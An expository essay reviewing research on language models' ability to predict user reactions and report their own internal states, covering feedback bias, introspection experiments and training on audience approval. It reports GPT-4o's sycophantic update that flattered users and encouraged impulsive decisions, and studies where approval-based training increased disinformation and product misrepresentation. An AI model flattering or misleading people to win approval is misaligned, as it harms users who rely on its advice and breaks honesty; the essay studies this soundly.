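Users' messages often don't make clear whether they are satisfied. One user who wanted an Instagram bio for a watch shop wrote only "SHORTER", which is a fairly clear complaint. But another asked for ten more uses for a brick, received them, and wrote "5 more". That user had marked the ten ideas as unsatisfying, though someone who loved them might have written the same thing. In a smaller set of Japanese conversations, a user told the chatbot that it had the wrong television program but hadn't marked the reply as unsatisfying.

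### The users who say nothing

Companies that run chatbots can't ask most users for private notes, so they rely on the feedback users volunteer. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant over nine weeks in 2025. The developers could click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on any reply, but did so for only 0.6% of turns. An LLM classified the wording of about 7% of turns as expressing negative feelings and about 1% as expressing positive feelings.

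In those messages, negative feelings outnumbered positive ones by seven to one, but in the private notes that Jin and colleagues collected, approval outnumbered complaints by about three to one. The tools and tasks were different, but some of the contrast is probably because satisfied users often don't mention it in their messages. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers have to write back when they are frustrated, to get a better answer, but have no need to when they are satisfied.

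Many displeased users don't say so either. In the conversations that Jin and colleagues collected, the private notes revealed about 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, while the users' messages revealed only 450. Users who give up and leave don't send another message. Nam and colleagues found that developers whose messages were more negative in one month were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next (a correlation of 0.15).

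This creates a selection problem. Suppose a fraction $d$ of replies disappoint their readers, a disappointed reader gives feedback with probability $a$, and a satisfied reader does so with probability $b$. The share of feedback that is negative is then

$$\frac{da}{da + (1-d)b}.$$

Suppose a quarter of 10,000 replies disappoint their readers. If 1% of disappointed readers and 0.4% of satisfied ones click a feedback button, the company receives 25 thumbs-down and 30 thumbs-up, so 45% of the feedback is negative. If the two rates are reversed, it receives 10 thumbs-down and 75 thumbs-up, so 12% is negative. The replies and the readers' opinions are the same in both cases. Collecting more feedback doesn't solve this, because the error comes from who responds.

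A model trained on this feedback could learn to predict the reactions of people who click feedback buttons but be wrong about everyone else's. The same problem affects research that uses follow-up messages as a record of what users thought.

### Predicting what users will judge an answer by

*Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real ChatGPT conversations to test whether models can anticipate what a user will want from a reply. An LLM inferred from users' follow-up messages what each user had hoped to get from an earlier reply, and found an average of 2.91 such expectations per conversation. Six models then read only the user's first message and listed what they thought the user would judge an answer by.

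Even with ten guesses, the best model anticipated only about 40% of the expectations. The models did worse on expectations about practical usefulness and following the user's constraints than on those about organization and presentation, and their own answers tended to fall short in the same areas. GPT-4o's answers scored highest for meeting users' expectations, averaging 2.72 out of 5, but GPT-4o was also the judge, and the next-best model averaged 2.69.

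Li and colleagues conclude that models disappoint users mainly because the models don't understand what users expect. The parallel between the two results is consistent with this, but it may also arise because some expectations are hard both to anticipate and to meet. The study tested GPT-4o and five small open models, so current models may do better.

The 40% figure probably makes models look worse than they are, because of the selection problem. People write follow-up messages about what a reply lacked, so the data rarely include expectations that the first reply met and consist largely of things that one chatbot had already missed. Users may also have formed some of these wishes only after reading the reply. A shopkeeper who reads "Don't sign" might then ask how to negotiate a lower rent, without having expected the first reply to cover it.

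A reply that satisfies one user may disappoint another. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,474 chatbot replies that 90 people rated from 1 to 5 while planning things like meals and trips in Chinese. LLM judges without access to a person's earlier ratings predicted these ratings poorly, with correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. The correlation rose to 0.36 when the researchers gave a judge a summary of the person's past conversations and ratings and adjusted its scores to the person's usual range.

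That is a large improvement, considering how little personal profiles helped models predict changes of belief. However, a much simpler method, reusing a rating from the person's own history, reached 0.33. Much of the benefit may therefore come from knowing how generously someone rates rather than what they like about a particular reply.

Personal context doesn't always help a model predict what a user will like. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) describes a test with users of a system that writes research reports tailored to their own papers. Four LLM judges were given the same context as the users and predicted which parts of the output each user would like. The test paired every disliked item with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would have been right two-thirds of the time, and none of the judges did better.

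### Faults that users notice and judges miss

If models can't fully anticipate users' reactions, users' complaints should help them improve. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved a model's performance on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is more useful than such results suggest, and that automated judges don't detect the improvement.

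They tested this in two ways. First, they planted errors in 500 good replies to difficult questions, for example by reversing cause and effect, and wrote a simulated complaint about each error. Second, they took 1,000 replies that real users had complained about. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each reply with and without seeing the complaint. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then decided whether each revision had fixed the fault.

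The same judge also compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint. The last column of the table shows how often the judge preferred the revision made with the complaint, counting only cases where that revision had fixed the fault and the other hadn't.

| Test | Fixed without complaint | Fixed with complaint | Judge preferred the fixed revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
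| Planted errors, Qwen | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real complaints, Gemini | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, Qwen | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(Don-Yehiya and colleagues also give 49.2% and 80.8% for Qwen's repairs of planted errors. The complaint made a difference of more than 30 percentage points either way.)

The first column is more informative about anticipation, since a model can be expected to fix more faults when someone points them out. When asked only to improve a reply, Gemini fixed 70% of the faults that real users had complained about, so it could often find what had bothered them. But the replies came from other models, and the researchers had removed complaints that reflected only personal taste, such as a user deciding that a recipe should be vegan. The result therefore measures Gemini's ability to notice mistakes more than its knowledge of how a text comes across.

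The figures for real complaints are shaky because the judge's decisions about whether a fault had been fixed agreed only weakly with a human check, at 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.81 for planted errors, so the 54.6% for planted errors is more trustworthy than the 34% for real complaints. The judge could also call a tie, which counted as a failure to prefer the fixed revision.

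Don-Yehiya and colleagues speculate that the judge misses these improvements because users' feedback contains information models lack. Another of their results points to a simpler explanation. When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. It could apparently detect most of the errors, but often missed them when the two texts also differed in other ways. The researchers also found signs that it favored stylistic changes over corrections.

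### The rollback of GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions three days later and then restored an earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

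A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

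The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favor agreeable replies. The update also made other changes, including to the model's memory of users, and OpenAI describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

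The case shows that people's immediate approval of a reply can differ from a more considered judgment of it. A shopkeeper might give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises their courage in signing the lease, then regret the advice when the rent is due. OpenAI doesn't report whether the users who liked the update later changed their minds, so the documented disagreement is between their quick approval and the judgment of the expert testers and, eventually, the company. In response, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

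All this is evidence more about the training signal than about what GPT-4o knew. None of the tests OpenAI describes involved asking the model how users would react to its flattery. Even a model with an excellent outward self-model might not have warned of a problem, because a prediction that the test users would like its replies would have been correct.

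## Is predicting readers easier than reporting internal states?

Suppose a chatbot tells a shopkeeper, "I'm 90% sure this lease is a mistake, and you'll probably find that blunt." The second half predicts a reader's reaction, which anyone can check by asking the shopkeeper. The first half reports an internal state, the model's confidence, which is harder to check. Researchers have compared such reports with the model's later answers, with the probabilities it assigns to words, with how often it turns out to be right, and with changes the researchers made to its activations.

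Even an accurate report may not show privileged access. A model's report that it is unsure about commercial leases may be accurate only because they are difficult for every model. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore compares models' reports of their own *temperature* with other models' guesses from the same text. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. A model that has just written a bizarre sentence might correctly infer that its temperature is high, but any other model could infer the same from reading the sentence.

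### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, built this comparison into a *cross-prediction test*. They asked models about answers they hadn't yet given, such as what the second character of their response to a prompt would be, or whether they would choose the option that made more money. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The test had four steps:

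1. The researchers recorded Llama 3.1 70B's answers to many prompts, then trained it on 30,000 questions about its own behavior, with the correct answers.
2. They trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about Llama.
3. They had both models predict Llama's behavior on six kinds of prompt that neither had trained on.
4. They repeated the process with the roles reversed.

| Whose answers | Predicted by the model itself | Predicted by the other model |
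|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the result can't be due to one of them being better at predicting in general. More data wouldn't have helped GPT-4o predict Llama much better, because its accuracy leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. The weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

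In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer more like another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new questions about itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions of its own answers matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behavior better.

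The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount" might internally produce "Fuji" and then extract "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, which requires simulating much more text. The training also didn't consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

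Self-simulation helps a model predict what it will write, but once a reply is finished, an outsider can read it too. So even if Binder and colleagues are right, a model may have no special insight into how its finished replies come across. Self-simulation could help it foresee, before writing, that its answer about the lease will be blunt, but a whole reply is much longer than the outputs these models could predict.

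*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a later study with smaller models, found no advantage for models judging claims about themselves. With training, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both became much better at judging yes-or-no claims about their own behavior, but each was equally good at judging claims about the other after training on the same data. Model size and the kind of question may both matter. Claims about behavior may follow patterns that an outsider can learn, unlike the second character of a particular answer, which doesn't follow from any pattern.

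### Comparing a model with its near twin

Llama might predict its own outputs better than GPT-4o can, even without introspection. You can probably predict which films you'll enjoy better than a stranger can, but an identical twin who shares your taste might do as well by considering what they would enjoy. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) therefore compared models with both similar and dissimilar models. Their 21 open models had between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, and some differed only in the random numbers that training started from.

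They used pairs of sentences such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", and measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

The other measure, $\Delta_{\text{stated}}$, comes from asking the model which sentence is better and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers. The researchers then correlated model A's stated preferences with model B's direct preferences for every pair of models, including each model paired with itself. If models can introspect, a model's stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model.

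On 294 sentence pairs that produced some disagreement, the two measures correlated no more strongly within a single model than between a model and its near twin or another member of its family. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and was significantly lower only between unrelated models, by 0.03. The results were similar when models chose which of two words better continued a text, including nonsense texts for which knowing English is little help.

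Song and colleagues acknowledge that this is a null result, and that larger commercial models might do better. They also suggest that the models in the cross-prediction test succeeded because researchers had trained them to predict themselves, whereas the models Song's team tested had no such training.

Another difficulty is that "Which is the better English sentence?" is a question about English, not about the model. Someone who often says "between you and I" may correctly call it a mistake when asked, and we wouldn't conclude that they can't introspect. The low correlations do show that a model's judgments of language draw on something other than the probabilities it uses to write. Similarly, Sieker and Zarrieß found that models could recognize a wrong word in a finished sentence and still produce it.

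### Knowing whether an answer is right

Confidence reports are the easiest internal-state reports to check, because researchers can test whether the answers a model is sure of are right. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, finds that studies disagree about whether models can judge their own knowledge well.

Scoring well on tests of confidence doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B learned to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Evidently, a strong model that knows the subject can judge an answer better than the model that gave it.

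Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's. On full sets of questions, the other model's activations were usually about as informative. But the two models succeeded or failed together on roughly 80% of factual questions, so a probe that only detected whether the second model would succeed would still be right about the first model roughly 80% of the time.

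The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes of a model's own activations now did better in every comparison, by about 5%. In mathematics, they still had no advantage. One explanation is that recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored, while a calculation is about equally hard for all models. The study used probes, so it shows that the activations contain this information, but not that a model can report it.

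### Acting on confidence without describing it

Models have read countless descriptions of people feeling sure or unsure, and may imitate them. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, avoided this problem by adapting tests designed for animals, which can't describe their confidence either. (*Metacognition* means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.)

In the Delegate Game, a model could answer a hard question or pass it to a teammate whose record it had seen. To score well, it had to keep the questions it was likely to get right. Ackerman compared its choices with whether it had answered the same questions correctly in an earlier test, adjusting for features such as topic and length that might make a question look hard. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the remaining correlation was at most 0.3. It reached nearly 0.5 when Ackerman instead compared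 the choices with how spread out a model's probabilities had been over the possible answers. This suggests that some models have a usable signal of uncertainty, though it is a poor guide to whether they are right.

In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. A model that could work out what it had probably said could avoid repeating it. Since models sometimes change their answers anyway, Ackerman compared the results with a version that said only that the answer had been "lost in transmission". Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. Only three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) succeeded on both sets of questions in a way that didn't fit simpler strategies, such as choosing at random.

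The main objection is that models might still be reacting to how hard a question looks, since no adjustment can cover every clue. Ackerman found that they relied heavily on such clues and often misread them. For example, several models passed more often on questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. In many cases, a question's surface features and the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer together predicted its decisions at least as well as its own uncertainty did. When models decide whether they know an answer, they seem to rely partly on their ideas about what people know.

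### Learning to predict accuracy

Models can learn to judge their chances of being right much better than they do by default. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, with accuracy defined as the probability a model assigned to the correct option. On new topics, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. This increase somewhat overstates the effect of training, because the models stated their confidence in words before training, while the researchers read it from a probe after training.

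They then asked what the models had learned, by comparing the predictions with how *consistent* a model's answers were. If a question has $M$ options and the model gives option $i$ probability $p_i$, then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln M}.$$

Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when the model always chooses the same one. A model that gives 97% probability to a wrong answer and 1% to each of the other three options has an accuracy of 0.01 and a consistency of 0.88. If it estimates its accuracy from its consistency, it will be badly overconfident about this question.

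The table shows the correlations for one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B.

| Training and test questions | Prediction vs accuracy | Prediction vs consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The test's arithmetic topics were very similar to those in training, but its medical topics were quite different. Across all the models, predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data and consistency on more distant ones. Yax and colleagues call predicting consistency "first-person" metacognition, because it seems to involve detecting a property of the model's own state. They compare predicting accuracy to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results.

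The experiment does not fully support these labels. A second model trained on the same data might learn equally well which questions get consistent answers, so showing that the skill is first-person would require the cross-prediction test. The trained networks also could no longer answer the questions themselves, so each was in effect a modified copy predicting the original's accuracy. All the models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may learn something different.

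### Planting a thought

The most direct way to check whether a model reports an internal state correctly is to put that state there. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using *concept injection*. To find the pattern of activations for a concept such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations on some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

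Lindsey's definition of introspection has four requirements. A report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and the model must not be able to infer the state from its own earlier output. The report must also come from an internal representation *of* the state, rather than just from a tendency to say a particular word. To test for these, Lindsey counted a trial as successful only if the model said it had detected something before naming the concept. The fourth requirement is the hardest, and Lindsey doesn't claim to have shown directly that the models meet it.

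Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4 performed best. With the most effective settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injecting the same concepts didn't make it more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't just making it agreeable. But its reports were unreliable. In one trial, after an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then said that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just two of 50 replies suggested introspection.

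Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that the model might have noticed only that something was odd. In the original test, every odd trial was also an injection trial, so the results could not show whether the model had detected the injection itself. They added trials that left the model's activations alone but told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B passed a version of the original test, but often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When they added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from an injected thought.

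Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' activations. Probes given only the words of the input, before the model had processed them, predicted the labels at least as well as the models did. The models' success therefore doesn't show that they had access to their own activations.

Their criticism of concept injection is narrower than their title suggests. They couldn't test Claude Opus 4.1, and they point out that a model might represent its own state correctly without knowing what caused it. They argue that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and its accuracy wouldn't show that it was monitoring itself in any richer sense. To find out whether a model does, researchers would need to examine how it produces the report.

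*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in open models to components that respond to a disturbance and suppress other components that would otherwise make the model answer "no". No single direction in the activations explains the effect, so the injections don't just push the model towards "yes". But these components react to many different disturbances, as a general alarm would, so the finding doesn't fully resolve the objection.

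The same study found that preference training can produce the ability to detect injected thoughts. Before this training, OLMo-3.1-32B reported injected thoughts about as often when there were none as when there were some. After training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, it reported them more often on trials with an injection than on trials without one, by 14 percentage points in one experiment. Training it to imitate only the preferred replies didn't help, and neither did randomly swapping which reply in each pair counted as preferred. So training meant to make replies more appealing to people also improved one kind of report about the model's internal state, at least in this artificial setting.

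Models may also represent more than they report. In Gemma3-27B, disabling the activity associated with refusing requests raised detection of injections from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied almost all injections, detecting only 0.3%. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms. A low score on reporting internal states can therefore reflect a habit of denial. Models' forecasts about readers also depend on how researchers phrase the question.

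### The case for an outward advantage

Pretraining data contains many examples of people's reactions to text, but no examples of the model's own activations. People do write about their own confidence and intentions, but this teaches a model how people describe themselves, not how to report its own internal states.

A model predicting readers' reactions also sees the same text they do. A report on an internal state depends on information travelling from one part of the network to the output, and that information can be lost on the way. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found clear signs of detection inside the Qwen model, but those signs faded in its last layers.

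*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) compares something like the two abilities in a single experiment. In it, 28 models played a game in which characters moved objects between containers and walked in and out of a room. If a teammate had missed a change and would have to name a container's contents, the model should tell them. If the model's own character had left while others stayed behind, the model should ask, because its information might be out of date. A model that always chose the same action would be right half the time.

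When models had to act without reasoning first, the most recent ones matched people at judging what teammates knew, but none did much better than chance at judging their own knowledge. Ten human participants did well at both. The models' gap between the two tasks shrank when they could reason before acting, and several then reached the human level at judging their own knowledge.

This fits the idea that it is easier for models to reason about other minds than about their own, but it isn't strong evidence. "You left the room" is a fact about a character in a story, and a model can work out what that character knows without examining its own state. The tasks also called for different actions, asking in one and telling in the other, so some of the gap might come from a tendency not to ask. Knowing what a teammate has seen is much simpler than predicting whether a shopkeeper will feel insulted.

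### The case against it

A model's internal state is present when the model writes, whereas its readers are absent and often disagree with each other. Researchers can also measure almost exactly how much probability a model assigns to an answer, but they can't measure as precisely how warm a reply seems.

Some of the best results on reporting internal states also come from studies of confidence. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75, and the models that Yax and colleagues trained reached a correlation of 0.73. By comparison, models have done only slightly better than chance at predicting whether a single argument will change someone's mind.

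But neither of those two results is quite a case of a model reporting its internal state. Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities directly from the models, and Yax and colleagues read the predictions from a probe. Before training, the confidence their models stated was almost unrelated to the models' accuracy.

Predicting the average reader's reaction to a finished text is probably easier than reporting internal states, because a model can do it just by reading well. This conclusion is based on what the two tasks require, and no study has shown that models are more accurate about their readers than about themselves.

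### Why the correlations can't be ranked

It would be convenient to settle the question by lining up the results.

| What was predicted | Compared across | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' impressions of a model, from its self-description (Contreras) | 25 models | 0.09 |
| Changes in people's beliefs, by GPT-4o (Shen and colleagues) | 1,035 conversations | 0.46 |
| How others see one's personality, by people (Kenny and DePaulo) | People | 0.51 |
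| Accuracy, by trained models (Yax and colleagues) | Questions | 0.73 |

But a correlation depends on the cases as well as on the forecaster. Suppose a model's forecasts of warmth equal readers' true average ratings plus random errors. If the ratings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the errors a standard deviation of $e$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + e^2}}.$$

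When the model's errors are one point, the correlation is 0.89 for a varied set of replies ($\sigma = 2$) and 0.45 for a set of similar ones ($\sigma = 0.5$). If so few people rate the varied replies that the reliability of the ratings is only 0.25, the expected correlation for those replies also falls to 0.45, even though the model's errors are the same size.

Correlations across models and across texts can have opposite signs. Suppose readers rate the warmth of Model A's three replies 2, 3 and 4, and Model B's 6, 7 and 8. Model A predicts 6, 7 and 8 for its own replies, and Model B predicts 2, 3 and 4. Each model ranks its own replies correctly, but the model that readers find colder predicts higher ratings. A study could therefore correctly report either excellent self-knowledge or the reverse, depending on whether it compared texts within each model or averages across models.

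A correlation across people has the same problem as one across models. The forecasters behind these figures also had different advantages. GPT-4o saw people's replies in the conversations it judged, and the models that predicted their own accuracy had trained on tens of thousands of examples.

### An experiment that would settle it

A fair comparison would have the same models make both kinds of prediction about the same replies. Researchers could have two open models of similar ability from different developers each reply to 500 yes-or-no requests for advice, such as whether to sign a lease.

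For the outward measure, 20 people would rate each reply for warmth. If two readers' ratings correlate at 0.3, the average of 20 has a reliability of about 0.90. For the inward measure, the researchers would put each request to the model another 50 times in new conversations and count how often it gave the same recommendation. This count shows how settled the model was on its advice, whether or not the advice was good. The requests should include some on which one model is settled and the other is not, since Ashuach and colleagues found self-knowledge only where models differ.

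Each model would then see every reply, including the other model's, and make two predictions: the average warmth rating and the number of times out of 50 that the author would repeat its recommendation. If $r_{A \to B}$ is the correlation between Model A's predictions about Model B's replies and the truth, then the advantage of predicting oneself is

$$\frac{(r_{A \to A} - r_{B \to A}) + (r_{B \to B} - r_{A \to B})}{2}.$$

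If one model is simply better at predicting everything, its lead cancels out. Here is one possible set of results, with made-up numbers.

| Prediction | A about A | B about A | B about B | A about B | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers' warmth ratings | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Repeated recommendations | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

In this case, the models predict readers more accurately than they predict their own consistency, but only the predictions of consistency involve self-knowledge. Existing results make this pattern plausible. If the self-advantage in the first row were clearly positive instead, the models would have information about how they come across that isn't available from the text.

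Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. Following Song and colleagues, the researchers could include a nearly identical model for each one tested, to check whether any self-advantage comes only from similarity. They could also show a model a reply it would almost never write and tell it that the reply was its own. The model's forecast of readers' reactions should depend only on the words, but its estimate of how often it would repeat the advice should fall. If that estimate stays high, the model is probably judging the reply by how confident it sounds.

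Warmth and consistency may still differ in how hard they are for anyone to predict. To measure this, the researchers could train a small, separate model to predict both from the text alone, much as Singh and colleagues used probes that saw only the input. They would also need to test several reader judgments and several internal quantities, because a result for one of each might not hold for others. They could then repeat the test after training the models on equal numbers of examples of each kind. If the models improved much faster at predicting readers, part of the original gap would be due to readers' reactions being easier to learn. If the two kinds of prediction became equally accurate, the gap would have come mostly from differences in the models' earlier training.

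## Training on readers' reactions and its effect on honesty

A true statement can mislead. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms. The buyer may assume that it also has many bedrooms, and waste a day viewing a house that doesn't. To prevent this, the seller has to foresee the buyer's assumption and correct it. But a seller who only wants people to view the house can use the same foresight to decide not to mention the bedrooms.

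Getting better at predicting how its outputs come across to readers can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, depending on what training rewards it for doing with those predictions.

### Predicting the user's next message

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained a model to predict how a user would respond to a draft, and to revise the draft before sending it. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and it worked with a user on mathematics problems, Python programs and documents. On each turn it could ask a question, submit its last draft as final or write a new draft. When it chose to write a draft, it went through a loop that the user didn't see:

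1. The model wrote a draft.
2. It wrote the reply it expected, in the user's voice.
3. A fixed set of rules classified the expected reply as satisfied or unsatisfied, by looking for signs such as question marks and the words "wrong" and "instead".
4. If the expected reply was unsatisfied, the model revised the draft and made a new prediction, up to three times. Otherwise it sent the draft.

To train the predictions, the researchers needed to know how the user would have replied to every draft, including those the user never saw. They could find this out only because the user was another language model, Qwen3-32B. After each conversation, they asked it how it would have replied to the discarded drafts. If $u$ is the user's reply to draft $d$ after conversation $h$, the prediction loss is

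$$L_{\text{pred}} = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(h,d,u)\in S}\frac{1}{|u|}\,\ln \pi_\theta(u \mid h, d),$$

where $S$ is the set of drafts, $|u|$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reply, and $\pi_\theta(u \mid h, d)$ is the probability that the model gives to that reply. (The full version also includes earlier drafts and predictions from the same turn.) In words, the loss measures how much the user's real reply surprises the model, per token. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3, and one that gives every token 0.5 has a loss of 0.7.

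At the same time, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the model for succeeding at the task and penalize it slightly for taking up the user's time. The table compares the full method with simpler ones. The writing score, out of 100, measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference document.

| Method | Mathematics problems solved | Coding tests passed | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|
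| Untrained model | 69.1% | 34.0% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 48.9% | 17.9 |
| Loop without the prediction loss | 77.8% | 47.0% | 18.0 |
| Loop with the prediction loss | 79.6% | 51.1% | 19.1 |

The full method solved 79.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Two-thirds of that gain came from the loop alone, and the prediction loss added the other 1.8 points. Those 1.8 points are about one standard error and so could be chance, although the prediction loss also raised the score in each of the other five comparisons. Adding the prediction loss to the loop also cut the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing, but barely changed that number in mathematics.

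The model got better at predicting replies when trained with the prediction loss. On a 100-point measure of shared words, the match between predicted and actual replies rose from 14 to 44 in coding, from 11 to 36 in writing and from 12 to 20 in mathematics. Without that loss, the scores ended between 13 and 16. Rewarding success alone taught the model very little about how users would reply, even though its own predictions decided when it stopped revising, so accurate ones should have helped it.

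We don't know whether any of this would work with people. The simulator, Qwen3-32B, comes from the same family as the model being trained, which may have learned phrases that this simulator responds well to. Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step.

The simulated user also had reference information about the task, so it could usually recognize a wrong answer. In mathematics, the rules classified 96% of its replies to wrong answers as unsatisfied, compared with 20% of its replies to correct ones. A shopkeeper asking about a lease, by contrast, often can't tell good advice from bad. If the model predicts that the shopkeeper will write "Great, thanks", that prediction shows only that the draft is convincing, and the loop would stop there. The reward in this experiment guarded against that problem because it was based on answer keys, software tests and reference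 documents instead of the user's approval.

### Rewarding the message that wins

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a similar prediction loss but rewarded the messages that an audience preferred. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people, each of whom wrote down their thoughts about the two messages and chose one. In the first version of the training, the model learned to imitate the message most of the audience chose. In the second, it also learned to predict each person's thoughts.

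GPT-4o then checked new messages for problems, such as claims about a product that its description didn't support. The table shows the percentage of messages with each problem.

| Problem | Qwen: before | Qwen: imitation | Qwen: imitation and prediction | Llama: before | Llama: imitation | Llama: imitation and prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
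| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behavior | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |

Training made the problem more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which became less common. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms. For example, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation nearly tripled but stayed below 5%.

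Learning to predict the audience's thoughts made little consistent difference. Models trained this way had more problems than those trained by imitation alone in six cases, fewer in three and the same number in one. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from rewarding whichever message the audience preferred.

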